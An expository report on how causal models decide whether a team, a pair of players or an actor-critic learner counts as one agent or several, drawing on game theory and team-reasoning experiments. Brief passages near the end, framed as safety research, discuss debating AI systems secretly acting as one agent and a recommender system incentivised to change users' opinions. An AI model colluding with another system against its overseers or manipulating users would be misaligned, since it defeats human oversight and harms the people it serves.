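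Swapping the payoffs of the two matching outcomes would not have shown this arrow, because member 1 still earns more by matching when member 2 is held at 1. The swap does show it if the experimenter makes member 2 pick at random with equal odds. Member 1's expected payoff is then 1 for picking 1 and ½ for picking 0 before the swap, and the reverse after it.

If we keep the payoffs as they are and move member 2 from 1 to 0, member 1 follows, so there is also an arrow from member 2's policy to member 1's. By symmetry, member 2's policy has the corresponding two incoming arrows, so the arrows between the policies form a loop.

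The arrows between the policies are not terminal, because member 1 would have no reason to care what its partner does if neither pick affected the payoff. The arrows from the payoff rule to each policy are terminal, because the payoff has no further effects to cut and a member stops responding once its pick no longer matters. These terminal arrows connect the two decisions through the payoff, so the pair counts as one agent under the coloring rule.

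The rule merges the two members just because they want the same thing, so it gives a quick answer about whose goal it is but ignores how the pair behaves. Two best-responding members can get stuck at (0, 0), which a single decision-maker who controlled both picks would never choose.

### The assistance game

Kenton and colleagues encountered this problem themselves in an *assistance game*, where a human and a robot work towards one utility that depends on the human's preferences. The human knows these preferences, but the robot can only infer them from what the human does. Each makes two decisions, and the coloring rule assigns all four to one agent. Kenton and colleagues call the resulting graph incorrect, but they believe the mechanized graph behind it is right and hope that changing the coloring rule will fix the problem.

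They could tell that the merged graph was wrong because they had started from a diagram with two agents. An experimenter who has only the measurements cannot make this check. In another of their examples, a single agent makes two decisions in a row, and a human may override either one. Both decisions serve one utility, and the rule gives them one color, this time correctly. The terminal arrows have the same pattern as in the two-agent example.

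They suggest checking the arrows between decision rules for a condition called *sufficient recall*. An agent has sufficient recall if the arrows among its own decision rules contain no loop, so it can settle its decisions one after another, with none depending on a later one. If a supposed single agent fails this condition, the experimenter could treat it as several agents.

The members of the two-choice game do fail it. Each member's best policy depends on the other's, so the repair would separate them. It would also separate the human from the robot, because the robot's best interpretation of the human's first move depends on the policy behind that move, and the human's best first move depends on how the robot will interpret it.

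Suppose now that member 2 sees member 1's pick before making its own. Member 2 only has to match that pick, whatever policy produced it, so the arrow from member 1's policy to member 2's disappears. This removes the loop, and the repair leaves the pair as one agent even if two people are playing. The mistake is understandable, because the pair always reaches the team optimum, as a single agent would. Member 1 knows that its partner will match, so it picks option 1, which gives a payoff of 2 rather than 1.

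### A single agent who forgets

The repair can also split one agent into two. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) describes Bob, who is playing matching pennies against Alice. He has to submit his move in advance and confirm it on the day, and he forfeits if the two moves differ, but by then he has forgotten what he submitted. His best choice at each step depends on what he does at the other, so his two decision rules form a loop. An experimenter who relied on sufficient recall would therefore conclude that Bob is two agents.

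In a forgetful version of the two-choice game, one person picks 0 or 1 in the morning, forgets the choice, picks again in the evening, and receives the payoff from the table. This version has the same mechanized graph as the game with two members who cannot communicate.

Game theorists use this equivalence when they represent a whole team as one agent with imperfect recall, a practice described in *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024). The paper also applies the idea to a single agent spread over several places, which may have to act in one place before learning what happened in another. Fox and colleagues likewise treat teams with poor communication as a case of imperfect recall. So the loop is evidence of a coordination problem between decisions, whether one person makes them or two.

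Looking for a common plan may help. Bob could choose both moves at the start and make the second without needing to remember the first. Fox and colleagues represent this by adding a variable that feeds into both decisions. Two members could do the same only if they first met or received the same instructions. A common plan would explain how the moves come to fit together, but it would not prove that there is one agent, since members who trained together may also share a plan.

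An *absent-minded* agent does not even remember whether it has already made a decision, so it has to use the same decision rule both times. Fox and colleagues give the example of a driver who earns 0 by taking the first exit, 4 by taking the second, and 1 by driving on. Since the junctions look the same, always exiting earns 0 and never exiting earns 1, but exiting with probability 1/3 at each junction earns 4/3 on average. With only one decision rule, there can be no loop between rules. Members that are copies of one network also share a rule, so the repair would not separate them.

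### Giving each member its own payoff

Another way to separate the members is to draw a payoff for each. Terminal arrows then run from the first payoff to member 1 and from the second to member 2, and the coloring rule finds two agents. This is legitimate if there are two payments, say into two accounts that the experimenter can change separately. If both members receive the same single number, the second payoff only duplicates the first. Kenton and colleagues advise against variables that constrain each other logically, as two copies of one number always do.

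Jørgensen and colleagues avoid the duplicate by treating a utility as a function of what happens rather than as a variable in the diagram. In one of their examples, two agents care about the number of bicycles in the world, one wanting more and the other fewer. The diagram needs only one variable for the bicycles, and each agent's utility is its own function of that variable. In the two-choice game, each member's policy can then count as an agent with the shared payoff as its utility, and the two members don't have to be treated as one agent. The drawback is that they assign agency to one decision rule at a time, so a person who makes two decisions counts as two agents until someone shows that a model with one agent fits equally well.

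When there are two separate accounts, a more informative experiment is possible. Suppose each account receives 1 at (0, 0), 2 at (1, 1) and nothing otherwise. We hold member 2 at 1 and announce that member 2's account will now receive 10 if member 1 picks 0. If member 1 wants only its own payment, it keeps picking 1, which earns it 2. If it values both accounts equally, it switches to 0, because that raises the total from 4 to 10. If both members value the accounts equally, each account has terminal arrows to both policies, and the coloring rule merges the pair again. This merge shows that the members care about each other's payments, which the shared payoff could not show, but two people who care about each other can still get stuck at (0, 0).

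### The four kinds of pair

The procedure separates agents from devices. Two devices that always output 1 respond to nothing, so their graph has no arrows between mechanisms and the procedure finds no agents. The procedure is much less useful for distinguishing the other three kinds of pair, in which the goal belongs to the members, to the team or to both.

| Where the goal belongs | Arrows between the two policies | Coloring rule | Coloring rule with the sufficient-recall repair |
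|---|---|---|---|
| Members only | Both ways | One agent | Two agents |
| Team only, and the planner knows when a pick is fixed | Both ways | One agent | Two agents |
| Team only, and the planner does not know | None | One agent | One agent |
| Both | Both ways | One agent | Two agents |
| Neither | None | No agents | No agents |

A planner who knows that member 2 will pick 0 will tell member 1 to pick 0 as well. A best-responding member would do the same on its own, so the planner's pair has the same graph as two separate members. If the planner doesn't know, it leaves member 1 at 1, and the arrows between the policies disappear. Kenton and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every agent responds well to every change of mechanism. Including it seems useful for teams, because who has to learn of a change before the behavior adapts is good evidence about who is deciding.

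The leave-one-out procedure also misses the pair in which the goal belongs to both levels. This pair's distinguishing behavior is a move from (1, 1) to (0, 0) after a payoff swap, which can happen only if both members are free to change. An experimenter who always holds one policy fixed while testing the other will never see it. She has to change the payoffs, fix neither policy, and observe where the pair ends up.

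### Frozen policies and trained teams

Kenton and colleagues generally count a program with a frozen policy as an agent only together with its training, just as they count a thermostat only together with its designers. They see this as an insight about simple agents, which get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

This means that when a pair has finished training and always plays (1, 1), the goal belongs to neither the members nor the team, as with the two devices. To find an agent, the experimenter has to change the game, train the pair again and compare the new policies with the old ones.

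How she retrains it can change the result. Suppose training gradually moves each member towards whichever pick currently has the higher expected payoff. Before the swap, picking 1 is better if the partner picks 1 more than a third of the time. After the swap, the threshold is two thirds. New members who start by choosing at random pick 1 half the time, which is above the first threshold and below the second, so they learn (1, 1) in the original game and (0, 0) in the swapped one. They follow the higher payoff, as a team with its own goal would. If training instead continues from the old policies, each member's partner nearly always picks 1. This rate is above both thresholds, so the pair stays at (1, 1), as members with separate goals would.

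The same learning rule therefore supports a team-level goal when it starts from scratch, but only member-level goals when it continues from where it left off. Anyone who says that a trained team "with its training process" has a goal should specify which process they mean. They should also specify what the process adapts. If a separate learner trains each member, each learner and its member can form an agent, but if one learner adjusts all the members together, the natural candidate for an agent is that learner with the whole team.

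Programs that learn while in use are hard to classify. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a Causal Perspective*, treat adaptation as a matter of degree. A human who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. They note that people can teach language models some things in the prompt, without changing the models' parameters.

Whether such a model has a frozen policy depends on what counts as the policy. The rule that maps the entire conversation to the next action stays fixed, but the rule the model follows in one round of a game can change as earlier rounds accumulate in the conversation. Kenton and colleagues use the per-round sense for a *bandit algorithm*, which repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the rewards. Its choice in round two depends on its reward in round one. When they drop the first round from the diagram,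 a direct arrow runs from the reward mechanism to the policy, so the algorithm counts as an agent. By the same reasoning, a pair of language models that keeps a record of past rounds could be one agent or two, without any retraining.

Everitt, who co-wrote the paper with Kenton and colleagues, has said in a discussion of it that he would like a notion of "proper agents", which adapt by themselves and do not merely inherit their agency from evolution, design or training. He thinks humans would qualify and ants probably would not. For trained teams, asking whether the team is a proper agent seems more useful than asking whether it is an agent at all, because almost anything built for a purpose has inherited agency.

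### What counts as a policy

Everitt was answering the researcher Ryan Carey, who argued that the definition works well only after somebody has sorted the variables into mechanisms and ordinary variables. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. Everitt replied that both would be different if evolution had taken place in another world, and that repeated trials give a natural way to sort the variables, as in the bandit example. Repeated trials seem to work for a game that an experimenter can run thousands of times, but they help less with a company or a one-off project.

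Roman Leventov, in a critique of Kenton and colleagues, objected that people and other reflective agents can switch policies after a single event. For example, a teammate may resolve to stop cooperating after one betrayal. The sorting relies on mechanisms staying fixed within a trial, and other players who know that a mechanism may change will plan for it. Leventov also argued that the procedure is not a workable way to discover agents from data, since an experimenter often cannot set a mechanism directly. Everitt largely conceded the practical point. He thinks the experiment is valuable mainly because somebody could run it in principle, which makes arguments about agents more precise.

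Kenton and colleagues describe another gap in the procedure that could matter for teams. If an agent's action affects its own utility only by changing another agent's policy, the action makes no difference to that utility when the other policy is held fixed. The procedure then classifies the action as a chance event and overlooks the agent. An example might be a team member who works hard so that others will adopt a habit of helping.

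The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with three variables: the blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer, and whether it reads correctly. With all three in the diagram, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the blueprint is left out, or the utility if the correctness of the readings is left out instead. In the two-choice game, leaving out member 2's pick makes member 1 the only agent and member 2 part of the environment. Leaving out the payoff results in no agents, because neither pick then affects anything in the diagram.

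Kenton expects that merging variables will usually preserve whether a system contains any agency, but not how many agents it contains. He has no proof of this, but the same paper gives an example in which a two-part learner becomes one agent in a coarser diagram. If he is right, the experiments are better for distinguishing the devices from the other pairs than for deciding whether the agents are the members or the team.

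Methods that only observe also tend to merge separate agents. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* proposes to find agents in unlabeled data by grouping variables that carry information about each other, then testing whether each group is statistically shielded from its surroundings. In simulations, the method quickly merged agents that shared resources or otherwise interacted. It also merged separate solar panels that responded identically to the sun. It would probably miss a pair that always plays (1, 1), because it first filters out variables that show no activity.

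Interventions can at least reveal what a system takes into account when it acts. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that face many local changes to their environment, including changes that hide some of their observations. For almost all decision problems of a certain class, if an agent performs near-optimally after every such change, its policies determine an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that matter to its utility. The model becomes exact as performance becomes optimal.

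The proof uses the points at which an agent switches from one option to another. In the two-choice game, for example, an experimenter can vary the probability that member 2 picks 1 and find that member 1 switches when that probability reaches one third. If mismatches are worth nothing, she can infer that (1, 1) is worth twice as much to member 1 as (0, 0). The theorem is about a single agent, however. If a team adapts well only as a whole, an experimenter might need all the members' policies to recover the model.

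## When one agent is a faithful model of several

Kenton and colleagues start without any agents and use experiments to find them, and their coloring rule merges members who share a payoff. Jørgensen and colleagues instead suppose that somebody already has a detailed model of the members and proposes a simpler model with one agent in their place. If both models give the same results for every intervention that can be represented in both, the simpler model is a *causal abstraction* of the detailed one, and the group counts as a collective agent.

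One agent is a faithful model of several if its goal predicts what they do together. The members do not need to share intentions or think of each other as partners, and they could even want different things, as buyers and sellers in a market do.

### Rational agents in a causal model

Both models are mechanized causal graphs. Each mechanism has an equation that gives its setting as a function of the settings of the other mechanisms. A *solution* is a combination of settings that satisfies all the equations. Policies can depend on each other, so a model may have several solutions.

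An equation describes how a policy responds, but not whether the response makes sense for an agent with a particular goal. Jørgensen and colleagues judge this with a *rationality relation*. For each context (a setting of all the other mechanisms), it lists the policies that an agent with a given utility function could reasonably adopt. The best-response relation lists only those with the highest expected utility, while a looser one might include any policy within a small margin of the best. A mechanism is an agent, relative to a rationality relation and a utility function, if its equation always yields a policy on the list.

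In the two-choice game, member 1's context consists of the payoff rule and member 2's policy. A member that best-responds in every context is an agent with the shared payoff as its utility. A device that always outputs 1 is not such an agent, because 0 is the only best response to a partner who picks 0. But anything counts as an agent with a constant utility function, including this device. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a *non-trivial agent* as one whose behavior, given what it observes, differs between at least two contexts. The device behaves the same way in every context, so it is at most a trivial agent.

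This condition excludes devices but still allows empty goals. A member that copies its partner out of habit behaves differently in different contexts, so it is a non-trivial agent with a constant utility function, even though this goal predicts nothing. Anyone who calls a team a non-trivial agent therefore still has to say what its goal is.

### Translating between the two models

To compare the models, an observer has to specify how the team's variables correspond to the members' variables. This takes three steps.

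| Term | What it specifies | In the two-choice game |
|---|---|---|
| Variable alignment | Which detailed variables each team-level variable stands for, with no detailed variable used twice | The team's choice stands for both picks, and the payoff stands for itself |
| Value mapping, τ | How to translate the values of those variables | Picks of 0 and 1 become the single choice (0, 1) |
| Intervention mapping, ω | How to translate changes to mechanisms, some of which may have no translation | Fixing the members' policies at 0 and 1 becomes fixing the team's policy at (0, 1) |

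Let M be the detailed model, M\* the team model and y an intervention on the members' mechanisms. Each solution of a model gives a probability distribution over its ordinary variables. If P(M; y) is the set of these distributions after the intervention, the two models are consistent when

τ(P(M; y)) = P(M\*; ω(y)).

The observer computes the left side by intervening on the members, working out what they could do, and translating the result into team-level terms. She computes the right side by translating the intervention first and then working out what the team could do. If the two sides agree for every intervention that has a translation, the team model is a *mechanized abstraction* of the detailed one. The empty intervention, which changes nothing, always has a translation, but fixing one member's policy alone does not, because the team model has only one policy for the pair.

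A mechanized abstraction is *strong* if every setting of the team-level mechanisms is the translation of some intervention on the members. Suppose two devices always output 1, and the team model describes them as a single agent that would move to (0, 0) after a payoff swap. If the intervention mapping does not translate any payoff changes, the model is still a mechanized abstraction, because it correctly predicts the output (1, 1) and its claim about the swap is never tested. To be strong, it would have to cover the swap, where its prediction would be wrong because the devices would still output (1, 1).

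### Why a shared payoff is not enough

Jørgensen and colleagues apply the definition to the two-choice game, with two best-responding members who cannot randomize. The detailed model then has two solutions, (0, 0) and (1, 1), while a team model with one best-responding agent has only (1, 1). The left side of the consistency equation therefore contains two distributions and the right side contains one, so the team model is not an abstraction of the detailed model. A shared reward alone does not make the members a single agent that pursues it. Removing interventions from the list would not make the team model an abstraction, because the two models differ even when nobody intervenes.

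The pair fails even if it happens to be at (1, 1), where the predictive scores could not separate the levels, because the detailed model leaves open which solution the members reach and the team model does not. If an observer knew that something always steered the pair to the better outcome, adding that fact to the detailed model would make the two models agree. So the result depends partly on how much the observer knows about how the pair came to play as it does.

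By this report's own calculation, a coarser team model does fit the pair. Suppose the team can only choose between matching and mismatching, and the model records only whether the payoff is positive. Each payoff rule the observer considers gives positive payoffs of any size to either both matching outcomes or both mismatching outcomes, and zero to the rest. Best-responding members always reach a rewarded outcome, and so does a single agent that wants a positive payoff. The pair is therefore a collective agent with the goal of getting a positive payoff, but not the goal of maximizing it. This holds only if the members cannot randomize, because in the randomized equilibrium, where each picks 1 a third of the time, they match in only five rounds out of nine on average.

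Solutions also leave out pairs that never settle. Suppose two members start at (0, 1) and, at each step, both switch to match the other's last move. They alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1) and never coordinate. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that learning programs can cycle and that their models, which describe equilibria, do not capture this.

### Members who choose as first movers

The result changes if the members choose in a different way. A *first mover*, in Jørgensen and colleagues' sense, chooses as if the other agents will adapt to its choice. It needs a belief about which other mechanisms are agents and what their utility functions are. It then considers the situations in which all those agents best-respond, picks the one that is best for itself, and makes the choice it makes in that situation.

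In the two-choice game, member 1 expects a payoff of 1 if it picks 0 and member 2 follows, and a payoff of 2 if it picks 1 and member 2 follows. So it picks 1. With u as the payoff rule, it chooses the d₁ that maximizes

max over d₂ of u(d₁, d₂).

Member 2 reasons the same way. The detailed model now has only one solution, (1, 1), as the team model does. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that the team model is a strong mechanized abstraction of a pair of first movers.

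Neither member moves first or sees the other's choice. Each acts on a false belief about the game, but the mistake does no harm because both beliefs lead to the same outcome.

These members do not respond to each other's actual policies. If an experimenter holds member 1 at 0, member 2 still picks 1, because it expects member 1 to follow. If the experimenter swaps the payoffs, both members move to 0 without needing to communicate. A pair under a planner would react to both interventions in exactly the same way, but here there is no planner, and each member reasons from its own utility function. Both members are agents pursuing the shared payoff under the first-mover relation, but neither is under the best-response relation, since member 2 does not adapt when member 1 is stuck. Whether the goal belongs to the members as well as the team therefore depends on which relation the observer uses.

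The shared payoff is still essential. In the game economists call the battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers football. If they go to the opera together, the opera fan gets a payoff of 2 and the football fan gets 1. Going to the football together reverses these payoffs, and going separately gives both of them 0. If each chooses as if moving first, each goes to their own favorite, expecting the other to follow, and both get 0.

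With more than two members, the definition assumes some of the coordination it is supposed to explain. Suppose three members earn 1 if all pick 0, 2 if all pick 1, and nothing otherwise. If one picks 1, the other two might both stay at 0, since neither would gain by switching alone. But under the definition, a first mover considers only the best of its followers' possible responses, so it expects both to pick 1.

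### Equal payoffs and conventions

Jørgensen and colleagues' example has a single best outcome. A variation devised for this report sets both matching payoffs to 1, so two outcomes tie for best. Each member then expects a payoff of 1 from either option. If member 1 breaks the tie by picking 0 and member 2 by picking 1, the outcome is (0, 1) and they earn nothing. A single agent controlling both picks would never choose that outcome, so the team model can fail for first movers too.

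The members could agree to always pick 0 when they are indifferent. This works if the two matches are tied for best, but not if the two mismatches are, because both members then pick 0 and again miss the best outcomes. No rule that tells each member which number to favor can cover both cases. The members could cover both with a rule about outcomes, such as ranking the four outcomes in advance and, whenever several are tied for best, each doing its part in the highest-ranked of those. To follow this rule, though, a member has to look for the best outcome for the pair and work back to its own part in it.

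Another solution is to give the members different roles. Suppose member 1 moves first and member 2 best-responds to member 1's actual policy. Member 2 then matches whichever of the tied options member 1 picks.

| Pair | Outcome if the matches pay 1 and 2 | Outcome if both matches pay 1 | Does the team model fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two best responders | (0, 0) or (1, 1) | (0, 0) or (1, 1) | No |
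| Two first movers | (1, 1) | Possibly a mismatch | Yes, if the best outcome is unique or they share a convention about outcomes |
| A first mover and a best responder | (1, 1) | A match | Yes |

The leader and follower reach the highest payoff under every payoff rule. Member 1, the leader, picks an option that is part of a best outcome, and member 2 completes that outcome. They need to know who leads, but they do not need a convention for breaking ties.

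The results for ties also depend on a technical choice in Jørgensen and colleagues' models, where each equation returns exactly one policy for each context. If an equation could return every acceptable policy, a team facing two equally good matches could settle on either one, and so could two best responders. The best responders would then fit the team model when both matches have a payoff of 1. Two first movers would not fit it, because they could reach any of the four outcomes.

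### What should we do?

Bacharach, Sugden, Gold and others say that players use *team reasoning* when they ask what they want as a group and then do their part in the best joint choice. *Theories of Team Agency* (2007) sets this out as explicit rules for inferring what to do from premises about the situation and the agents' goals. The agent in these premises can be a group, whereas standard decision theory allows only individuals.

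In the two-choice game, team reasoners pick 1, as first movers do. Gold and Colman add the condition that a uniquely best outcome exists, so ties are a problem here too. But team reasoning and first-mover choice diverge when the members have separate payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma that Gold and Colman discuss, two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. A first mover expects her partner to defect whatever she does, because defecting always earns him more, so she defects as well. Team reasoners who want the highest total payoff both cooperate, which earns them 6 together.

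By Jørgensen and colleagues' test, two such team reasoners would fit a model with one agent that maximizes the total, provided they break ties the same way. They would be a collective agent even though their individual payoffs conflict. A shared reward is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a group to have a single goal.

Bacharach and Sugden disagree about when people team-reason. Bacharach thinks it depends on how a person happens to see the situation, and that she may team-reason without being sure that her partner will. Let w be the probability that the partner also team-reasons, and suppose that anyone who doesn't picks 0. If w is 0.4 and team reasoners all pick 1, they get 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 on average. If they all pick 0, they get 1 for certain, since both kinds of partner then pick 0. As Gold and Colman describe the theory, the team reasoner would therefore pick 0.

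An individual best responder who thought her partner had a 0.4 chance of picking 1 would do the opposite, because 0.4 is above one third. She takes her partner's policy as given, while the team reasoner chooses a policy for all team reasoners.

Sugden requires each member to have some assurance that the others will do their part. Gold and Colman report that in his later work a convention can count as a team-reasoning solution even if it is not the best one, as long as everyone does better than they could guarantee alone. The pair at (0, 0) meets this standard, because each member earns 1 and could guarantee only 2/3 by randomizing. But a model with one agent that maximizes the payoff would not fit these members, so members can reason as a team in this later sense and still fail the abstraction test.

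### What people do in these games

The two-choice game cannot show how people reason, because every leading theory predicts that they will pick 1. Pulford, Colman and Lawrence (2014), in *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games*, describe a theory close to first-mover choice, in which people act as if their partner will anticipate any choice and best-respond to it. The theory makes a prediction only if the resulting choices form an equilibrium, so it makes none for the couple who disagree about the opera.

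They tested the theory in two experiments, with 72 and 127 participants, using games with three options. In the first experiment, the theory made a prediction for six of the games they analyzed. In four of these, between 78 and 89 percent of participants chose the predicted option. In the other two, where the predicted outcome paid each player only 1, 21 and 39 percent did. So people may abandon first-mover reasoning when it leads to a poor result. Pulford and colleagues note that symmetric games like these cannot distinguish first-mover reasoning from team reasoning.

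In *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) compared team reasoning with a theory in which people best-respond either to a partner who picks at random or to a partner who best-responds to random picks. They had 126 students play 18 games without feedback. In each game, a student and an anonymous partner chose among three circles and earned money only if they chose the same one. The circles differed only in their payoffs and their positions on the screen. The table shows four of the games, with the student's payoff first in each pair.

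| First circle | Second circle | Third circle | Share choosing the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 11, 11 | 96.0% |
| 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 9, 9 | 13.5% |
| 10, 9 | 9, 10 | 9, 9 | 69.0% |
| 10, 9 | 9, 10 | 8, 7 | 1.6% |

Team reasoning predicts the third circle in all four games. In the second game, for example, partners who cannot tell the first two circles apart and choose between them will match only half the time, for an average of 5, while the third circle offers a certain 9. Yet most students tried for 10 and split almost evenly between the first two circles, so two students drawn at random would have matched only about four times in ten. They had the same problem as the first movers with tied payoffs, and few of them chose the third circle to avoid it.

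Best-responding to a random partner does no better as a general explanation. It predicts that nobody will choose the third circle in the last three games, but 69 percent chose it in one of them. Faillo and colleagues conclude that people use both kinds of reasoning and that payoffs influence which one they use. For example, people are more likely to use team reasoning when the collectively best outcome pays everyone equally. Most students did not fall into fixed types, although less than 10 percent may have used team reasoning throughout.

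Earlier results were also mixed. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, ran two experiments, one of which supported team reasoning and the other its rival. As Faillo and colleagues describe them, some of the games had four outcomes worth 10 to each player and one worth 9. Large majorities in Amsterdam picked the 9, while people in Nottingham chose all five options about equally often. The Amsterdam participants had also played games in which the odd one out was a natural meeting point, which may have led them to pick the odd one out here too. *Focal Points Revisited* (2017) reports on games designed so that team reasoning and best-responding to a random partner would lead to different choices. Its results rule out best-responding to a random partner and fit team reasoning as the most common behavior.

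The team model describes only what people do together, so the abstraction test gives the same result whether they reach the best outcome by team reasoning or by first-mover choice. But a strong abstraction has to hold for every payoff rule that the team model includes, so it fails if they reach the best outcome in only some of those games. Most of these students would fit a model of a single payoff-maximizing agent if the model covered only games with one obviously best outcome, but not if it also covered the game with two 10s and a 9.

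### Members that respond to nothing

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result, their Proposition 16, that rules out some collective agents without a search through possible goals. A member has an *independent mechanism* if its policy is the same in every context. The proposition states that the team is not a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold:

- The team model is a strong mechanized abstraction of the detailed model.
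- All the members whose decisions make up the team's decision have independent mechanisms.
- The value mapping for what the team observes is *injective*, meaning that it never translates two different observations into the same one.

The proof takes any two contexts for the team, such as the original payoffs and the swapped ones. Because the abstraction is strong, some intervention on the detailed model produces each context. The members have the same policies under both interventions, so they respond to any given observation in the same way. Injectivity keeps this true after translation into team-level terms. The team model must therefore describe the same behavior in both contexts, by the consistency equation. Since this holds for any two contexts, the team never changes its behavior and cannot be a non-trivial agent.

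In the two-choice game, the team observes nothing before it chooses, so the injectivity condition holds automatically. Two devices that always output 1 therefore cannot form a non-trivial team under any utility function.

A constructed example shows what can go wrong without injectivity. Suppose two devices observe a lamp that can be green, amber or red, and output 1 only when it is red. The team model records only whether the lamp is green. At first, the lamp is green half the time and amber otherwise, so the devices never output 1. An experimenter then makes the lamp green a quarter of the time and red otherwise, so the devices output 1 whenever it is not green. In the team model, the pair has changed its response to the same observation, and it counts as a non-trivial agent with at least a constant utility function. But neither device has changed its rule. The pair appears to adapt only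 because the team model treats amber and red as the same.

The proposition applies to trained programs whose policies no longer change, if the detailed model leaves out their training. A team of these programs may react to what it sees in sophisticated ways and still be only a trivial agent, because its reactions are part of a fixed policy. The proposition doesn't apply if the model includes training, because the policies then depend on the payoff rule, or if even one member adapts. Even if all the members adapt, they may not form a team, as the two best responders show.

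Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this could help with safety methods that rely on AI systems opposing each other. In debate, for example, two systems argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. It would be useful to know that the debaters cannot be acting as one agent with its own goal. For now, the proposition could rule this out only for debaters with fixed policies, and Jørgensen and colleagues describe it as a first example of the theorems they want.

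## A two-part learner and countries that vote

Jørgensen and colleagues also use their definition to find collective agents in two systems whose parts lack the goal that the whole appears to pursue. One is a learning program made of two parts, and the other is a simulated world of five countries whose citizens vote on pollution.

### An actor and a critic

Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it for the results of its actions. In the *actor-critic* method, the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor learns to choose the actions with the highest estimates. The actor's objective therefore depends on the critic's estimates, and the critic's objective depends on how the actor chooses actions. According to *Bi-Level Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients* (2025), the critic exists only to help the actor in its search.

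Kenton and colleagues study a one-step version. The actor picks an action A, which affects a state S, which determines the reward R. The critic supplies a list Q of predicted rewards, one for each action. The actor's utility is the prediction for the action it picks, Y = Q(A). The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when the prediction matches the reward.

Both utilities differ from the reward. An actor whose critic predicts too much reward gets a high utility even if no reward arrives, and a critic gets the same utility for correctly predicting a reward of 0 as for correctly predicting a reward of 1.

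Suppose there are two actions, and the reward is 1 in a good state and 0 in a bad one. The first action leads to the good state with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.7. An accurate critic predicts expected rewards of 0.2 and 0.7, so the actor picks the second action. If an experimenter raises the first probability to 0.9 and lets both parts adapt, the predictions become 0.9 and 0.7, and the actor switches to the first action. A single agent that wanted the reward would do the same.

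| Situation | Critic's predictions | Actor's choice | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chances, 0.2 and 0.7 | 0.2 and 0.7 | Second | 0.7 |
| First chance raised to 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 | First | 0.9 |
| Same change, critic frozen | 0.2 and 0.7 | Second | 0.7 |
| Same change, actor frozen | 0.9 and 0.7 | Second | 0.7 |

If the experimenter freezes either part, the pair stops adapting. The goal of getting reward therefore depends on the coupling between the two parts, and neither part would keep that goal on its own.

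### Two agents and a puzzle about incentives

The discovery algorithm finds two agents here. If the experimenter holds the critic's predictions fixed and changes the chance of reaching the good state, the actor does not respond, because its utility depends only on the predictions. The critic does respond, but only because the state affects the reward. Each adapts for the sake of its own utility. No terminal arrow connects the actor's pair of variables to the critic's, so the coloring rule keeps the two apart, whereas it merged the two members who shared a payoff.

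This result is reasonable, but it made the pair's incentives hard to explain. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an *instrumental control incentive* as an agent's ability to influence its utility through some variable. For example, suppose a website chooses which posts to show a user. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. If the website's utility depends on clicks, it may have an incentive to change the user's opinions. Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal diagram with one decision allows for such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the utility.

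In the actor-critic diagram, the actor's choice affects the actor's utility, and the critic's predictions affect the critic's utility, without passing through the state or the reward. Considered separately, neither part has an incentive to influence the state or the reward, but together they steer both. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised this problem in 2019, using a diagram in which the critic was the only agent, and questioned whether such diagrams were a reliable guide to incentives.

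Kenton and colleagues answer that the diagram was wrong. The system has two agents, so a criterion for one agent doesn't apply, and a better criterion would have to capture the two agents' joint influence. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) leaves the extension to several agents and decisions for future work. Kenton and colleagues also offer a coarser diagram with a single agent, whose action affects the state and then the reward. The criterion gives the expected answer for this diagram, but they do not prove that the diagram is valid.

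The problem matters for safety because designers may split a system in two to remove a bad incentive. Everitt and colleagues had suggested rewarding the website for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for actual clicks. The path from the posts to the website's utility then avoids the user's changed opinions, so the design looks safe. But companies commonly fit such models to past clicks. If users start reacting differently to the posts, the next user model will reflect this, and the website will adapt to it. The user model then has the same role as the critic. Kenton and colleagues think the proposal probably assumed a model built in some other way, which the diagram could not show. They conclude that the criterion is reliable only if the rules for non-decision variables do not respond to other rules.

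### The pair as one reward-maximizer

The missing proof is Proposition 17 of Jørgensen and colleagues. Let p(a) be the probability that action a leads to the good state, and let g and b be the probabilities of a reward in the good and bad states. The expected reward of action a is

v(a) = p(a)·g + (1 − p(a))·b.

In the detailed model, the critic sets Q(a) = v(a) for both actions, and the actor picks the second action if Q(second) ≥ Q(first). The one-agent model leaves out the critic and both utilities. Its only decision-maker picks the second action if v(second) ≥ v(first).

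Substituting the critic's rule into the actor's gives the single decision-maker's rule. The two models therefore predict the same action, state and reward for every setting of p, g and b, including when the experimenter fixes the action. Every setting in the one-agent model corresponds to the same setting in the detailed model, so the abstraction is strong. The one-agent model's decision-maker always best-responds with the reward as its utility, so the actor and critic together form a collective agent with a goal that neither part has.

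This is better evidence than a good statistical fit, because the translation between the models leaves every retained variable unchanged and has no adjustable parameters. But the proposition does not cover interventions on the critic, which have no counterpart in the one-agent model, so freezing the critic breaks the agreement without contradicting the proposition. An engineer who used only the one-agent model would not learn that tampering with the critic's predictions could redirect the whole system.

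### When the critic is wrong

In the proof, the critic's predictions are correct for both actions, including the one the actor doesn't take. The critic's utility doesn't require this, because if the actor always takes the first action, the prediction for the second never affects the critic's error.

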